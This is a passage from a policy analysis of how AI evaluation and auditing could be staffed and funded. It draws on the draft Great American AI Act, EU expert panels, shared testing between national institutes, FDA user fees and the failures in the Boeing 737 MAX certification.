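The draft Great American AI Act goes further than the state laws because it would put the auditors under a federal oversight body. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, CAISI would license private verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. Every large developer would have to retain one of these organisations to check its compliance and assess whether its framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The second task is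 much closer to an evaluation, since an auditor can't judge whether a safeguard is adequate without knowing how dangerous the model is.

CAISI would receive the audit reports, so it would not have to start each inquiry from nothing. It would also have to write licence conditions, examine applicants and check the quality of audits. The draft authorises $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, along with fees from auditors and large developers, and allows CAISI to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. Congress would still have to appropriate the $100 million separately. If it created the licences without providing the money, CAISI's evaluators might have less time for testing than they do now.

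Representative Lori Trahan drafted the act with Obernolte. Her office argues in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that private auditors are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same innovative methods as the developers. Private auditors can hire faster and pay more, but they would recruit from the same small group of specialists as CAISI.

The draft also makes auditors immune from claims for losses caused by a model they have audited. Without some protection, perhaps few firms would take the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. With complete immunity, an auditor that missed a serious problem would mainly risk losing its licence, and CAISI would need enough skilled staff to notice the failure. Transformer notes that developers also would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

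The full act had not become law by early December 2026. In July, representatives introduced a stand-alone bill with its audit and transparency provisions (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In late November, Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 (Vedomosti, 2026, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*). Any bill that hasn't passed by then will expire. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, and Lau, Frame and colleagues say it is unclear what form their AI legislation will take (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

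Mehr News Agency, relaying a Reuters report, describes another federal bill under which developers would pay evaluators regardless of the result. The second-hand account doesn't name the bill. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their evaluation, and the department could ask a judge to stop the model. The reporting requirement would help a small agency by alerting it to the worst cases first.

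### Expert panels and research centres

The EU's scientific panel adds 60 experts to the AI Office's much smaller safety unit, but they are not full-time evaluators. If each expert gave ten days a year, the panel would supply 600 days, or 120 staff-weeks, enough for three standard tests at the rate assumed earlier, provided the experts did nothing else. Member states can also ask the panel for help with their own enforcement.

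The panel is probably more useful for judging evidence than for producing it. A biologist on the panel might need only two days to see that a provider's test was too easy, which could save the AI Office's staff weeks of work on the wrong question. The AI Act requires panel members to be independent of AI providers. This reduces conflicts of interest but excludes many of the people who have tested frontier models most recently. If the AI Office appoints panel members to evaluate a model, it still decides what to do with the result.

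In the US, the Federation of American Scientists proposes giving some of the assessment work under Executive Order 14409 to federally funded research and development centres. These are independent organisations with long-term government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The Defense Department would name qualified centres as outside assessors, while government officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. An outside body could then catch the NSA's mistakes, which the federation says nobody can do now.

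The centres have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies concerned. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. They might still hesitate to contradict the government department that funds them. The federation accepts that an extra assessor takes time and money but thinks the existing contracts make this manageable. Those contracts don't guarantee that staff are available, however. If a centre's cyber specialists already work for the Defense Department, testing AI models would take them away from that work.

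An existing centre could start sooner than a new one, which would first need a sponsor, a budget and buildings. Even so, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre for the Commerce Department, which would combine a private organisation's flexibility with a federal mission. The centre might recruit people who would never accept a civil service job.

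### Sharing tests and automating them

National institutes can divide testing among themselves. Suppose four institutes each want to test a model for the same four risks, at ten staff-weeks per risk. If each institute tests for all four, together they use 160 staff-weeks. If each tests for one risk and spends two staff-weeks checking each of the other three results, they use 4 × (10 + 6) = 64. The 96 staff-weeks saved could go to testing other models.

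Cavanaugh and Camilleri count institutes like AISI in ten countries besides Britain, so AISI has partners to share tests with. Its Inspect software makes sharing easier because evaluators can run one another's tests without rebuilding them. The software also makes it cheaper to start a private testing firm. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for British firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and that the UK's national accreditation service then certify the firms. They warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, who would have to write those requirements.

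Dividing the work among institutes succeeds only while each has access to the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI regained access 17 days after the White House asked for models to be withheld from it. If AISI had been the only institute testing for one of the four risks, nobody would have tested for it in that time. Each institute therefore needs some ability to cover for the others, which reduces the saving from dividing the work.

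Automated evaluation doesn't depend on a foreign government, but its mistakes are harder to notice. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told AP that earlier methods looked only at the final answer. An agent might book the right flight but make a huge mistake in the process. Evaluators would discover it only by examining all the agent's steps. AI models can search those steps, as in CAISI's transcript reviews, but they may miss the same kind of mistake every time.

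Evaluators can estimate how many problems the software misses by reading a random sample of the transcripts it clears. Suppose it clears 2,000 and they read 100. If they find no problems, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of the cleared transcripts contain one, because a higher rate would usually have produced at least one in the sample. Reading the sample takes 50 hours at the transcript length and reading speed assumed earlier. But 3 percent of 2,000 is 60 transcripts, and one of them could contain the only sign of a rare, dangerous capability. Sampling is a good check on the software's general accuracy, but it would probably miss such a case.

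### What drug companies' fees bought

Charging the industry is one way to pay for outside help and the staff who supervise it, and drug regulation offers more than 30 years of evidence on this approach. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying fees when they applied for approval, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers. In exchange, the FDA accepted targets for review times. By 1997 it was supposed to review 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months and urgent ones within six.

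The US General Accounting Office found in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. Over the same period, the FDA's other work received a smaller share of its budget.

Extra staff may explain faster drug approvals better than the source of the money does. Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues found in *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003) that more review staff meant faster approval, whether companies or taxpayers paid for them. For AI oversight, this is a reason to treat fees as one way to hire evaluators, with no advantage over an ordinary budget except that legislators may accept them more easily.

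The deadlines were also linked to safety problems. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the first group. The estimate was very uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) because few drugs are ever withdrawn. FDA officials replied that some of the data were wrong and that corrected figures showed no reliable difference. A 2012 paper by Carpenter and his colleagues again linked approvals just before deadlines to more withdrawals and severe warnings.

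The fee law may still have done more good than harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most 56,000. Faster review can help patients overall even if a rushed final month lets some bad drugs through. AI regulators have less to gain from the same bargain, because releasing a frontier model two months earlier rarely saves lives the way releasing a new cancer drug earlier can.

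Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, would set a tighter deadline for AI reviews. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, which could be extended by another 30. If the government didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model, so a shortage of evaluators would lead directly to releases without a completed review. The drug law is safer in this respect, because a company still can't sell its drug when the FDA misses a target.

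### Fixed fees, revenue-based fees and free credits

A fixed fee burdens small firms more than large ones. The FDA has recently charged more than $4 million for a new drug application with clinical data, whatever the applicant's size, though a small company can get its first fee waived. If an AI agency needed $100 million a year from ten developers, a fixed fee would be $10 million each.

| Developer's revenue | Equal share | Share of revenue | Fee at 0.05% of revenue |
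|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $10 million | 1.7% | $0.3 million |
| $60 billion | $10 million | 0.017% | $30 million |

The 0.05 percent rate would raise the full $100 million if the ten had combined revenue of $200 billion. This rate is fairer to the small developer, but the agency would get almost a third of its budget from one company and might hesitate to do anything that would reduce that company's sales. Revenue also varies more from year to year than an agency's wage bill, so the law would have to adjust the rate or let the agency keep a reserve.

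Illinois charges large developers a "pro rata" share of what its law costs to administer. The Illinois General Assembly didn't define how to calculate that share, so officials might divide the cost equally or by revenue. Developers below $500 million in revenue pay nothing, which protects start-ups but means that a developer suddenly owes a share when it reaches the threshold. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a federal AI authority that would be funded by charter fees and would also manage government testing. The proposal was still a framework, not a bill before Congress, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) described it in late November.

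Companies can also contribute in kind. Eastern Eye reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for a British biosecurity initiative centred on a planned £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab. Credits let researchers run the companies' models without paying for each use, but they can't pay a biologist's wages and they tie research to the donors' models. They probably cost the companies less than their face value. The lab isn't known to have power over developers, so the conflict of interest is milder than it would be at a regulator. If AISI relied on such credits to test the same companies' models, a donor could weaken the testing of its own models by not renewing them.

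### What went wrong with aircraft certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees confirm on its behalf that much of a design meets the rules. When Boeing was certifying the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them, roughly one for every 33 employees.

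The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' command. It relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. On two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, the sensor data were wrong and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

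The FAA had kept the right to examine anything it considered risky, but it could use that right only if it knew what was risky. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation experts from the US and nine other authorities, concluded in 2019 that the FAA hadn't understood MCAS well enough to assess it. Boeing hadn't fully informed the agency of the changes. Because the FAA no longer followed the design closely, it depended on Boeing to tell it when something needed another review.

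Delegates were also under pressure from their employer. The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 percent of the delegates who replied had perceived undue pressure. An AI auditor who works for a separate firm is less exposed to such pressure than a Boeing employee, but the difference may be small if one developer provides half of the firm's income. Rules that forbid payment by result, as in Illinois and California, don't stop a developer from choosing a more agreeable auditor the next year.

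In December 2020, Congress stopped the FAA from delegating certain critical design features until the agency had reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would respond. An AI agency could apply the same principle by running the first test of any new kind of capability itself and delegating only later ones. It could also require developers to report every substantial change they make to a model after an outside evaluator has tested it. New tools or better agent software can change what a model can do, just as the stronger MCAS changed the aircraft.

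The agency would also have to keep enough evaluators in each field. If CAISI handed all its biology tests to licensed firms, its biologists might leave for those firms, and nobody there could then tell whether a licensee's methods were out of date. In the example at the start, repeating one test in ten takes 40 staff-weeks for every ten tests. The repeats catch some errors and give a few government evaluators regular practice on current models.
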